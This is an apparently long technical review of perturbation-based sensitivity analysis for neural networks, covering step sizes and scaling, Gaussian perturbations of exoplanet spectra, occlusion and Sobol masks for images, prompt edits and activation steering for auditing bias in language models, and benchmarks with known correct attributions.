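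Comparing effects per unit means little when the units have nothing in common, as with beats and degrees. Using standard deviations solves this problem but makes the result depend on the particular group of patients. On a ward where many patients have a fever, temperature might have a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the two variables would then tie at 5. A few extreme values can also inflate a standard deviation, so Scholbeck and colleagues mention alternatives such as a percentage of the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values. None of these measures works for a yes-or-no variable, such as diabetes coded as 0 or 1. If a tenth of patients have diabetes, the standard deviation is 0.3, but a patient's value can only change by 1.

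A less obvious problem with percentage perturbations is that their size depends on where the scale's zero is. Ten per cent of 20 °C is 2 °C. The same temperature is 68 °F, and ten per cent of that is 6.8 °F, or about 3.8 °C.

An analyst can also easily apply a step on the wrong scale. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that the step has to match the variable's scale at training time, so an extra kilogram is a step of 1,000 if the model was trained on data in grams. Many networks receive inputs that software has rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Adding 1 to such an input adds a full standard deviation, which would be 10 beats in the example rather than one.

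*Time-varying sensitivity analysis for mixing in chaotic flows* (2025) notes that the size of Morris scores, unlike that of Sobol indices, depends on how much the model's output varies overall. An analyst therefore needs to put two networks' outputs on a common scale before comparing a Morris score of 5 from one with a score of 2 from the other.

### Changing neighbouring inputs together

The shape of a perturbation can matter as much as its size. Clarke, Yip and Nikolaou (2026), in *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes*, tested this on the spectra of planets outside the solar system. When such a planet passes in front of its star, its atmosphere absorbs more light at some wavelengths than at others. A spectrum records how much light the planet blocks in each of many narrow wavelength bands, called bins. Astronomers use the spectrum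 to work out how much water and other gases the atmosphere contains, with a program called a retrieval.

Clarke and colleagues began with TauREx-III, a retrieval that searches for simulated atmospheres whose spectra match the observed one. It isn't a neural network. They chose it because the physics of the simulation shows independently which wavelengths ought to matter. The data were a Hubble spectrum of the planet HD 209458 b with 18 bins, and they compared two rules:

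- The single-bin rule moves one bin up or down and leaves the others alone.
- The Gaussian rule moves a bin by the same amount and its neighbours by less, following a bell curve that falls to half its height 0.05 micrometres from the centre.

They based the width of the bell curve on simulated spectra, in which the correlation between two bins falls at about this rate as they get farther apart. Each rule used shifts of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the bin's measurement uncertainty in both directions. That made 108 retrievals per rule, averaging 36 minutes each.

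For each of the 18 bins, Clarke and colleagues plotted the retrieved amount of water against the size of the shift and calculated the slope between each pair of neighbouring sizes. Each response map shows the slopes for one pair of sizes across all the bins. If the size of the shift didn't matter, all the maps would look alike.

| Result for water | Single-bin rule | Gaussian rule |
|---|---|---|
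| Mean correlation between maps from different sizes | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Correlation of one map with the physics-based reference | 0.32 to 0.76 | 0.63 to 0.81 |
| Share of the perturbation that the best-fitting atmosphere reproduced | 33% | 76% |
| Median response to a shift of one uncertainty, relative to the retrieval's own random error | 2.6 | 7.3 |

The third row explains the first, because gases absorb over ranges of wavelengths. Hardly any atmosphere produces a spike in a single bin, so the retrieval treats most of the spike as noise. The remaining response is weak, not far above the retrieval's random error, and its slope often changes sign from one spike size to the next. A smooth bump looks much more like what an atmosphere could produce, so the retrieval adjusts its gas estimates to fit it.

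Part of the disagreement between the single-bin maps is random error, which more computation could reduce. The Gaussian rule also makes a larger change overall, because it moves several bins by up to the amount that the single-bin rule moves one, and a larger change of any shape would stand out more clearly from the noise. The difference in how much of the perturbation the retrieval can fit is harder to attribute to size, because the fit is already expressed as a proportion of the change.

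Under the Gaussian rule, the retrieved amount of water depended most on a gap between two absorption bands, at 1.27 to 1.32 micrometres, although water absorbs most strongly around 1.4 micrometres. Different mixtures of water and cloud fit the 1.4-micrometre band equally well, so the gap is needed to distinguish them. Lowering the spectrum in the gap reduced the retrieved water much more than raising the spectrum increased it, perhaps because a higher cloud layer can account for a raised gap but not a lowered one. Testing only upward shifts would therefore have underestimated the gap's effect.

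Clarke and colleagues then applied the Gaussian rule to a neural network trained on about 80,000 simulated spectra of another planet, HAT-P-26 b. Testing 101 sizes of shift on each of the network's 60 bins required 6,001 retrievals, which took under three seconds on a laptop. They estimate that TauREx-III would need about 39,000 hours. The network's estimate of sulphur dioxide responded most strongly around 4.04 micrometres, where that gas absorbs. Its estimate of carbon dioxide barely responded at the centre of that gas's band, and raising the spectrum there lowered the estimate of water. TauREx-III behaved similarly on the real spectrum. Heavier gases make the atmosphere more compact, which shrinks every feature in the spectrum, so a taller feature can indicate less water.

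The correlations of 0.69 and 0.27 come only from TauREx-III, and a neural network might not show the same gap. Unlike TauREx-III, a neural network doesn't search for a matching atmosphere, so nothing directly makes it ignore a spike. But this network's training added fresh random noise to every spectrum, which may have made it less sensitive to isolated spikes.

The result of a smooth perturbation depends on the width of its bell curve. A wide curve makes it harder to tell which wavelengths matter, while a narrow one again produces unlikely spectra. The perturbation also accounts only for correlations between neighbouring wavelengths, but wavelengths further apart can be correlated too. Sulphur dioxide, for example, absorbs at both 3.65 and 4.04 micrometres. Scaling is also still a problem, because noise differs between bins. The first bin of the HAT-P-26 b spectrum is 54.5% noisier than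 a close neighbour, so shifting it by three times its own uncertainty moves the neighbour by 3.7 times the neighbour's uncertainty, which exceeds the intended limit of 3.

Changing the value of one bin shows how much the retrieval depends on that measurement when all the others stay the same, while changing a group of bins shows which part of the spectrum the retrieval uses. The single-bin test is useful to an astronomer worried about a faulty pixel.

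### When the data change

A perturbation rule that fits the data more closely can also make the result more sensitive to changes in the data. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) kept the network fixed, altered the data used for averaging, and measured how far the averages moved. It compared partial dependence, which sets a variable to a chosen value in every sample and averages the outputs, with conditional dependence, which averages the outputs only over samples that already have a similar value.

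In one example, a model outputs 1 if x1 and x2 have the same sign and 0 otherwise. If the share of samples with a positive x2 rises from 50% to 75%, the partial dependence at any positive x1 rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Baniecki and colleagues prove that if the output never exceeds B in absolute value, the average can move by at most 2B times the total variation distance between the old and new data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. In the example, B is 1 and the distance is 0.25, so the limit is 0.5, twice the actual movement. For partial dependence, the distance is measured on the other variables across the whole dataset, while for conditional dependence it is measured only among samples with the chosen value, where even a small change to the dataset can produce a large distance.

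Baniecki and colleagues compared the robustness of partial dependence and conditional averages, using neural networks trained on credit data, diabetes data and a synthetic dataset. In some tests they added random noise to two influential variables, and in others they used a search algorithm to alter those variables in whatever way moved the average most. Partial dependence was more robust on average, probably because conditional averages use fewer samples, so each altered sample counts for more. The search could still change the results drastically in most of the diabetes tests, but the synthetic data was harder to manipulate. Baniecki and colleagues warn that their estimates of the conditional distributions are prone to error, which could affect the comparison.

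This is an advantage of unrestricted replacement, but it doesn't answer the objection that the method relies on impossible inputs. A very stable average can still describe the network's behaviour where no data exist. Stability can even be a bad sign. When Baniecki and colleagues added noise to the networks' weights, accumulated local effects often changed far less than the other two methods, even when the networks became much less accurate. They count this as a failure because a description of a network should change when the network does.

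### Reporting the range over which a conclusion holds

No single perturbation is right for every purpose, so the analyst can vary the perturbation and report the choices used. The following procedure does this for a specific conclusion, such as "x1 matters more than x2".

1. Write down the conclusion, the subset, the output scale and the score before running anything.
2. Choose a range of step sizes, from roughly the measurement error up to the largest change that could really happen, in both directions.
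3. Count how many synthetic inputs leave the data at each step size. Compare step sizes on the same base samples, so that a change in the result can't come from a change in the samples.
4. Plot the total change and the change per unit against the step size.
5. Repeat the analysis with a different scaling and at least one other rule, such as conditional replacement or moving correlated variables together.
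6. Report where the conclusion holds and where it fails.

The table shows the mean absolute output change for samples A to D of the example network.

| Perturbation | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Add 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Subtract 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Move to the other end of the observed range | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap in every other sample's value | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

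As before, adding 1 misses the effect of x2. Shifting each variable by the same amount ranks x1 above x2, whatever the amount. But x1 only ranges from 0 to 1 in the data, so any shift of more than 1 takes it outside the observed range. When each variable is moved across its own range, or given values from other samples, x1 and x2 rank equally.

Different rules often disagree on real networks too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six explanation methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. When two methods disagree, it recommends first checking that both explain the same output and the same input variables, then comparing their replacement and reference values, and then measuring each method's sampling error against a larger run. A disagreement is worth reporting as real only if it remains after all these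 checks.

A fair report on the example network would need to include three results. A one-unit shift in x1 changes the output more than a one-unit shift in x2, but moving either one across its observed range changes the output equally. Changing x3 had no effect under any rule.

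## Perturbing images and text

A single pixel rarely means anything by itself, unlike a variable such as temperature or age. Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, studied two networks that search for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or a ring. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels, and changing one pixel has a negligible effect on the score. Words carry more meaning than pixels, but a prompt can convey the same fact in several places. If a prompt describes Mary as a woman who has lost her job, replacing "woman" with "man" leaves the name "Mary", which still suggests a woman.

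The analyst has to decide what counts as an input variable before perturbing an image or text. In an image, it could be a region or a property such as brightness. In a text, it could be a word or a fact that several words convey.

### Covering part of an image

The simplest method, occlusion, covers one region of an image with a plain-coloured patch and runs the network again. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the usual score, which is the original output minus the new output, so a positive score means the region supported the prediction. Moving the patch across the image produces a map of scores.

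Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested how much such maps depend on the patch. Their network finds floodwater in satellite radar images of 512 by 512 pixels. It labels every pixel as water or background, so it has no single output to subtract. They therefore averaged the change in the probability of water over all the pixels the network had labelled as water, excluding those under the patch.

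Covering an image with side-by-side patches takes 4,096 runs if the patches are 8 pixels wide, 256 if they are 32 pixels wide and 16 if they are 128 pixels wide. Small patches gave detailed maps but low scores, because each one changed so little of the image. Large patches gave higher scores, but if a patch covers a narrow river and both its banks, its score can't show which of them mattered. Patches that followed the outlines in the image reduced this problem. The fill also affects the map, since the darkest value in a radar image looks like water. Some combinations of patch and fill produced maps that contradicted each other.

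Analysts can also use their knowledge of the subject to choose the shape of a patch. In a typical lens, the distant galaxy's light appears at a certain distance from the centre, so Jacobs and colleagues covered thin rings of different sizes. A ring at 1.3 arcseconds had the largest effect, lowering the average score for simulated lenses to about 75%. No ring affected the scores of ordinary galaxies. These results are expected if the networks respond to the distant galaxy's light, because covering that light can make a lens look ordinary but can't make an ordinary galaxy look like a lens.

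### Covering many regions at once

Occlusion can miss regions that substitute for each other. Suppose a network outputs 1 if at least one of a cat's eyes is visible and 0 otherwise. Covering either eye alone leaves the output at 1, so both eyes score zero.

Random masks solve this problem. If we cover each eye independently with probability one-half, both are covered a quarter of the time, and the output is then 0. Each eye's first-order Sobol index, the share of the output's variance it explains on its own, is 1/3. Its total index, which also includes interactions, is 2/3.

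Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, apply this idea to whole images:

1. Divide the image into an 11 by 11 grid, which gives 121 regions.
2. Draw a number m between 0 and 1 for each region.
3. Fade every pixel in the region towards a reference value such as black: new value = m × old value + (1 − m) × reference value.
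4. Run the network on many such images and compute the indices with Jansen's estimators.

With 32 masks in each of the two starting sets, this takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs per image. The variables are the 121 values of m, not the pixels. The analyst draws these values independently, so the variance splits into separate contributions even though neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The faded images may still look unlike anything in the training data.

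To compare methods, Fel and colleagues covered regions of 2,000 photographs in order of importance and measured how fast the network's score fell. For one network, their method's result was 0.121, where lower is better. RISE, a random-mask method, got 0.127 with twice as many runs. Occlusion got 0.350, which was worse than the 0.235 from covering pixels in random order.

The ranking changed for text. On two networks that classify film reviews, removing one word at a time gave the best results. On BERT, one of the two, it scored 0.531, against 0.662 for the Sobol method (lower is better). The Sobol method's random masks removed half the words on average, often including the ones that decided the answer. With masks that removed far fewer words, it did about as well as removing single words.

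A total index has no sign, so it can't show whether a region supports or opposes a prediction. Fel and colleagues also offer a version that takes its sign from occlusion. That version would fail in the cat example because occlusion gives zero for both eyes.

These maps show where a network is sensitive but not what it detects there. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a 2024 doctoral thesis, Fel reports that the maps helped users find biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones.

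### Rotation, brightness and blur

An analyst can also change a property of the whole image. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) did this for a network that detects defects in photographs of welds. They made 1,000 versions of one photograph with random combinations of brightness (0 to 2 times the original), rotation (up to 30° either way) and tilt (up to 20° either way). They then fitted a polynomial to the network's log-odds and calculated the Sobol indices from its coefficients.

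| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Tilt alone | 0.370 |
| Brightness alone | 0.171 |
| Rotation alone | 0.110 |
| Tilt with brightness | 0.162 |
| Tilt with rotation | 0.096 |
| Brightness with rotation | 0.030 |
| All three together | 0.061 |

Tilt has a total index of 0.69, the sum of every row that involves it, compared with 0.42 for brightness and 0.30 for rotation. More than a third of the variance comes from interactions, so testing the camera's angle and the lighting separately would miss much of the effect. These shares apply to one photograph and depend on the chosen ranges. The brightness range, for example, includes 0, a completely black image that a working camera in a lit factory would hardly ever produce.

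For a second network, which checks the emblems on BMW cars, Bahr and colleagues rotated the emblem, adjusted a lamp and took 100 new photographs instead of editing existing ones. The interaction between rotation and brightness had the largest share, 0.403, although the polynomial fitted this network less well.

Changing a property can also reveal a mismatch between the training data and the images the network will receive. Jacobs and colleagues trained their networks on simulated lenses with a telescope-like blur of about 1 arcsecond. Increasing the blur lowered the networks' scores, as expected, but reducing it lowered them too. The images they had searched for new lenses were sharper, with a blur of about 0.8 arcseconds, so they concluded that the search may well have missed several lenses.

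### Editing a prompt

For text, the analyst can write a template with a slot for each fact, then change only one slot. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used such a template to turn the records of 1,000 German loan applicants into prompts. Each prompt lists 20 facts, such as savings, housing and credit history, and instructs a language model to classify the applicant as a good or bad credit risk. They made three versions of each prompt, with the gender given as female, male or unknown.

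Changing one fact while holding the others fixed is harder in ordinary prose. To make a gender-neutral version of a set of medical exam questions, Cyberey and colleagues had to replace every gendered term. They also dropped questions in which the patient's sex could affect the right answer, because a change in the output on those questions would not indicate bias.

In the credit task, the output is the probability of "Bad" divided by the combined probability of "Good" and "Bad". The analyst can calculate this because a language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Apart from tiny computing differences, the same prompt always gives the same result, so one run per prompt is enough.

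Often, though, the analyst sees only written answers, which the model samples at random. Suppose it answers "yes" to a prompt 80% of the time and "no" the rest of the time. Two answers to that prompt will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If an analyst changes a word and gets a different answer, the difference may be due to sampling alone, so the analyst needs to compare many answers to the original prompt with many answers to the edited one.

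### Comparing distributions of answers

In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) propose distribution-based sensitivity analysis, which works with any model that can be sampled repeatedly.

1. Split the prompt into words, numbers and punctuation marks.
2. For each one, find a few replacements with nearly the same meaning. Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 for synonyms.
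3. Make an edited prompt for each replacement, leaving everything else as it was.
4. Collect many answers to the original prompt and to each edited one. The published code uses 40 by default.
5. Convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Two answers that recommend the same treatment in different words then count as almost the same.
6. Calculate the energy distance between the two sets of answers: twice the average distance between an original answer and an edited one, minus the average distance within each set.
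7. Shuffle the answers between the two sets 500 times and recalculate. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.
8. Average the results over the replacements, and over every place where the word occurs.

If the answers are only "yes" or "no", we can do step 6 by hand, counting the distance between two answers as 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an edit lowers the share of "yes" from 80% to 50%. The average distance is 0.5 between the original and edited sets, 0.32 within the original set and 0.5 within the edited set, so the energy distance is 2 × 0.5 − 0.32 − 0.5 = 0.18. If the share stayed at 80%, the energy distance would be 2 × 0.32 − 0.32 − 0.32 = 0.

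Even when the edit has no effect, the calculated distance averages about 0.016 with 40 answers in each set, because the formula includes each answer's zero distance to itself. The shuffled sets have the same bias, so the p-value accounts for it.

Replacing a word with a synonym tests the effect of wording without testing whether the model uses the underlying fact. For example, replacing "hypertension" with "high blood pressure" should leave a medical recommendation unchanged, so a low score for that word doesn't mean that blood pressure has no effect on the recommendation. To test that, the analyst would have to replace the condition with a different one, which changes only step 2 of the procedure.

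In a clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, which Rauba and colleagues took as confirmation that the model was stable. That conclusion is too strong, because a test with few answers can easily miss a real effect. Averaging p-values can also hide a real effect. If one synonym has a p-value of 0.01 and another has 0.59, the average is 0.30, which does not look significant.

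The word rankings differed greatly between the seven language models, with rank correlations from −0.07 to 0.44 and only 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Rauba and colleagues attribute this to real differences between the models. Random error could also produce low correlations, and ranking the words twice for the same model, using new answers each time, would help show how much it contributes.

For a 60-word prompt with three synonyms per word, the procedure requires 7,240 answers: 40 for each of the 180 edited prompts and 40 for the original.

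### Gender and race in four decision tasks

Cyberey and colleagues used prompt edits to audit language models in four simulated decisions.

| Task | What the model decides | How the prompts convey gender or race |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Whether an applicant is a bad risk | Stated gender |
| Court case | Whether to convict, and whether to impose a death sentence | Dialect of a sentence the defendant said |
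| College admissions | Whether to admit an applicant | First name |
| Medical exam | Which of four answers is right | Stated gender or ethnicity |

Their measure of bias is the group disparity:

disparity between A and B = average result with the group set to A − average result with the group set to B.

The result is the predicted probability of bad credit in the first task, and the rate of conviction, admission or correct answers in the others. Everything else in the prompts stays the same, so this is the signed mean change in output from switching B to A.

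Changing the stated gender in the credit task had little effect on Llama-3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. The probability of bad credit was 0.69 percentage points lower for women than for men. Cyberey and colleagues then replaced the stated gender with first names, using US birth records to find the share of people with each name who are female. The table gives the disparities for three models. The last column is from a different test, which changes gender inside the model.

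| Model | Stated gender | Names with a large majority of one gender | Names almost exclusive to one gender | Internal change, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | −0.69 | −1.26 | −4.26 | −5.11 and −4.82 |
| Ministral | −1.16 | −1.02 | −2.94 | −2.36 and −0.93 |
| Fin-Llama3 | +1.10 | −0.44 | −1.84 | −3.66 and −2.15 |

All three models favour women when tested with the most gendered names. An auditor who changed only the stated gender would have concluded that Llama-3.1 shows almost no bias and that Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, slightly favours men.

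But names convey more than gender. For Llama-3.1, the disparity is more than three times as large for the most exclusive names as for the wider group, although both groups are strongly gendered. The most exclusive names may also differ in other ways, such as the age or origin of the people who have them.

### Changing gender inside the model

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word in a prompt. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. Steering moves the activations along that direction, which changes how the model responds.

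To find a direction for gender, Cyberey and colleagues used sentences full of gender stereotypes. They measured how strongly the model associated each sentence with women or men, and used these values as weights when averaging the activations. The difference between the two averages gives the direction. They then gave the model loan applications with the gender listed as unknown and changed the activations at one layer:

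new activations = h − ρv + λkv.

Here h is the original list of numbers, v is the gender direction with length 1, and ρ measures how far h lies along v from a neutral point. Subtracting ρv removes any existing gender signal. Adding λkv puts back a chosen amount, with λ running from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The scale k comes from the range of gender signals in a separate set of stereotyped sentences.

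For example, suppose a layer has only two numbers, the neutral point is (1, 4) and v is (1, 0). An application with activations (3, 5) has ρ = 2, so removing its gender signal gives (1, 5). With k = 2 and λ = 0.5, the new activations are (2, 5). The second number stays at 5 because the second entry of v is 0.

The remaining layers then run as usual. Cyberey and colleagues repeated this for 11 values of λ and fitted a straight line to the outputs. The slope is the internal score in the table above. It measures the effect of increasing λ by 1, but going from fully masculine to fully feminine is a change of 2. The size of an internal score is therefore not directly comparable with that of a group disparity, which compares women with men, but the two can still be compared on direction and on whether they are close to zero.

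In the credit and court tasks, several models had a small disparity under prompt edits but a large internal score. In the admissions and medical tasks, most effects were below one percentage point under both methods. Neither method therefore found bias everywhere, which would have made it useless for an audit.

Steering might also disturb information unrelated to gender. To check, Cyberey and colleagues calculated first-order Sobol indices for the other facts in the prompts. In the admissions task, grades had an index of 0.41 for Llama-3.1 when the prompts contained no name, gender or race. The index was 0.40 after editing names or stated groups, 0.40 after steering gender and 0.38 or 0.39 after steering race. In the credit task, steering changed the leading indices by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07.

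These results suggest that steering disturbs the other facts less than adding a name does. But if steering doubled the effect of every fact, all the indices would stay the same. Comparing the total variance before and after steering would reveal such a change.

### Does an internal change match any real prompt?

Cyberey and colleagues conclude that the internal test reveals real risks of bias that ordinary prompt edits miss. The main objection is that steering may put the model in a state that no prompt could produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that this almost always happens, but this gives the objection limited support because the proof concerns only exact matches. Prompts are made of separate words, so they can produce only scattered points in the space of activations, and even a tiny random change will almost always miss all of them. The proof does not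 establish how far steered activations are from those of real prompts, which matters more.

Steering can move activations much further than they move naturally. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering with the change in activations when two models naturally switch from one task to another. The steering that worked was 77 times the size of the typical natural change in one model and 26 times in the other, while steering by a natural amount had little effect. Steering can also move activations in the wrong direction. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studied tasks such as counting forward through the days of the week. Moving the activations in a straight line took the outputs far from their natural path, while following a curve fitted to real activations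 kept the outputs close to that path.

Cyberey and colleagues' method partly avoids the problem of size because it derives k from real sentences. But those sentences are full of stereotypes, and a loan application that mentions gender once may produce a much weaker signal. The method also adds the same shift at every position in the text, which a real mention of gender probably would not do. An auditor could measure ρ for applications that state a gender or include a name, then steer only within the range of those values.

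For credit scoring, the results with names support Cyberey and colleagues' reading well. The names appear in real prompts, and they show the same direction of bias as the internal test in all three models in the table. This also means that better-chosen prompt edits could have revealed the bias without access to the model's internals.

The results of the court task are less convincing. Steering towards the direction for Black speakers raised the conviction rate in all four models tested, but when the prompts stated the defendant's race, the conviction rate in all four was lower for Black defendants than for white ones. For Llama-3.1, the disparity was −14.4 percentage points with stated race, while the internal score was +3.2. For Saul, a model trained on legal texts, the score was 19.7 with one version of the race direction and 4.6 with another.

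Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the models may associate sentences with racial groups differently from how people label them. Alternatively, training may have made the models more lenient when a prompt mentions race openly, while less obvious signals still count against a defendant. The internal test can't distinguish between these explanations. More prompts could help, such as ones that vary the strength of the dialect without stating race, as the names did for gender.

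## Tests where the right answer is known

A sensitivity estimate can be precise but wrong, so researchers need to check a method on a case where they already know the answer. In the ten-variable test, they wrote the formula that generated the data, and in the exoplanet study, they knew from physics which wavelengths ought to matter. But "the right answer" can mean either the variables that generated the data or the variables that the trained network uses.

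### Two standards of correctness

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on just two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and another near the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network learned to classify both images correctly, and still did so when shown only the objects near the edges. When shown only the central objects, it did no better than guessing. It had learned to ignore the central objects, although they distinguish the two images just as well.

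A method that correctly gives the central objects a score of zero for this network would fail a test based on how the researchers designed the images, while a method that wrongly highlights those objects could pass.

The network standard is easy to apply to a variable that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years from their age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not their body mass index. Unrestricted Shapley values gave body mass index a score of zero, as the network standard requires, but conditional Shapley values gave it some importance. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a method that estimates importance from the data and a model's predictions without running the model, so it can only aim for the data standard.

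Most tests on simulated data check the network and the method together. If the ranking is wrong, either the network didn't learn the intended relationship or the method misdescribed the network. High accuracy makes the first explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, as the two-image example shows.

### The comparisons of 2003 and 2004

Gevrey and colleagues compared seven methods on one ecological dataset in 2003. The task was to predict the density of brown trout redds (egg nests) from habitat characteristics. The perturbation method was Scardi and Harding's random-noise method. Pizarroso and colleagues describe it as scoring each input by the change in the network's error.

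| Place | Method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Partial derivatives | Most complete results |
| 2 | Profile method | Showed how each variable contributed across its range |
| 3 | Perturbation, and a calculation from the network's weights | Ordered the variables well, but lacked stability |
| 4 | Two improved stepwise methods | Gave identical results that did not express the contributions clearly enough |
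| 5 | Classical stepwise method, which adds or removes inputs | Poorest results |

The methods could be compared only on how complete, stable and plausible their results were, not on whether they were correct, because nobody knew how much each habitat variable really mattered. A method with stable results can still be giving the same wrong answer every time.

Olden, Joy and Death raised this objection a year later in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*. They simulated data from relationships they had chosen, then compared each method's ranking of the variables with the true one. The connection weights method had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking and was the only one that consistently ranked every variable correctly. The other methods, including perturbation, scored between 0.28 and 0.74 and identified only the first few important variables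 or none. Perturbation placed somewhere between connection weights and Garson's method, which did worst despite being the most popular in ecology at the time.

A third study reached a different result. In *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) perturbed the inputs by randomising them one after another. Their method ranked the inputs correctly by importance on all their simulated datasets and did at least as well as connection weights.

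In each simulation study, at least one of the researchers who ran the test had proposed the winning method. The researchers also chose the simulated relationships, and a method can do well on some relationships and fail on others. For instance, the connection weights method gives every variable in the three-variable example network a score of zero.

The 2003 comparison could not have detected a method that was consistently wrong. The 2004 comparison could, but only for the kinds of relationship it simulated. It also scored methods against the relationships in the data rather than those the networks had learned, so some methods may have scored low even though they accurately described networks that had learned the relationships imperfectly.

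### Networks with hand-set weights

Researchers can be sure what a network uses if they set its weights themselves. Zhang and colleagues built a 17-layer network that identifies which of several coloured patches covers the most pixels in an image. It recognises colours using ReLUs. For a whole number x,

G_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, and

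E_N(x) = ReLU(G_(N−1)(x) − G_N(x))

is 1 only if x equals N. With N = 5, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, while 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0 and 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0. Combining three of these checks, for red, green and blue, identifies a colour. The rest of the network counts the pixels of each colour. Every pixel in a patch therefore matters equally and the background doesn't matter, so the correct map of importance is known for every image.

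Zhang and colleagues scored each method on how much of its map fell on relevant pixels and how many of the relevant pixels it found. Occlusion passed when it covered pixels with the true background colour, a very dark grey with a brightness of 20 out of 255, but failed when it used black. They had built the network to respond unpredictably to colours it wasn't designed to handle, as a trained network might. Black probably failed because covering even the background with it changed the output. LIME passed or failed depending on which software divided the image into regions.

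The test can show that a method is unreliable for some networks, but passing it doesn't show that the method works for all of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one.

Other researchers have trained networks on data with a known answer built in. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified existing datasets and found deficiencies in three common explanation methods. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) compared pairs of models for which the relative importance of a feature was known. Some methods tended to give too much importance to features that mattered less. The networks in both studies are more realistic than networks with hand-set weights, but it is less certain which features they use.

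### Deleting the variables that seem important

For most trained networks nobody knows the right answer, so researchers often use a deletion test instead:

1. Rank the variables in each sample by their estimated importance.
2. Replace the top 10%, say, with an uninformative value such as the average.
3. Measure the network's accuracy on the altered samples.
4. Repeat with larger shares of the variables.

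The faster the accuracy falls, the better the ranking is supposed to be. But accuracy can fall because the samples have lost useful information or because they are unlike the data the network was trained on.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the second effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of photographs correctly on ImageNet, a large image collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs remained, but the original network could not use it. A model may behave differently on inputs that are recognisably unlike real data, so a clean result on such inputs is weak evidence of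 how the model behaves on real data.

Zhang and colleagues used their hand-built network to check deletion tests and two related tests. For each test, they ranked explanation methods by test score and by agreement with the known answer, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| Test | Network responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours | Network ignores unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
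| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Insertion, which adds the most important pixels first | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Sensitivity-N, which changes random groups of pixels | 0.65 | 0.81 |

All three tests were less accurate when the network responded unpredictably, and none was fully reliable even when it didn't.

Deletion tests are also partly circular when the method being tested is based on perturbation. If occlusion scores pixels by turning them black, it has an advantage in a test that turns pixels black, even if black is a misleading replacement.

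### Separating lost information from artefacts

In *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2022) estimate how much of the fall in accuracy comes from perturbation artefacts, their term for the effects of the network's reaction to unnatural images. They replace pixels with those from a heavily blurred copy of the image instead of deleting them.

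They ran the test in two orders, starting with either the most important or the least important pixels. Let F be the total loss of accuracy in the first order, measured as the area above the accuracy curve, and U the total loss in the second. Each is the sum of a part due to lost information and a part due to artefacts:

F = F_info + F_art

U = U_info + U_art.

Only the totals can be measured directly. To learn about the artefacts, Brocki and Chung repeated both runs with masks made for other, randomly chosen images and shifted by a random distance. These masks have realistic shapes, but they contain no information about which pixels matter in the new image. Both orders should therefore remove about the same amount of useful information, and the difference between the new totals, F′ − U′, should come from artefacts alone:

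F_art − U_art ≈ F′ − U′.

Since U_art can't be larger than U,

F_art ≤ U + F′ − U′.

Subtracting this limit from F gives the smallest loss that could be due to missing information. The table shows the results for a network trained on ImageNet, with up to 40% of the pixels replaced and all losses multiplied by 100. For every row, Brocki and Chung took U and U′ from squared SmoothGrad, which had the smallest U, to get a tighter limit.

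| How pixels were ranked | Total loss | Most that artefacts could explain | Loss due to missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the output | 12.6 | 1.7 | 10.9 to 12.6 |
| Integrated gradients, which average slopes between a black image and the real one | 14.8 | 1.6 | 13.2 to 14.8 |
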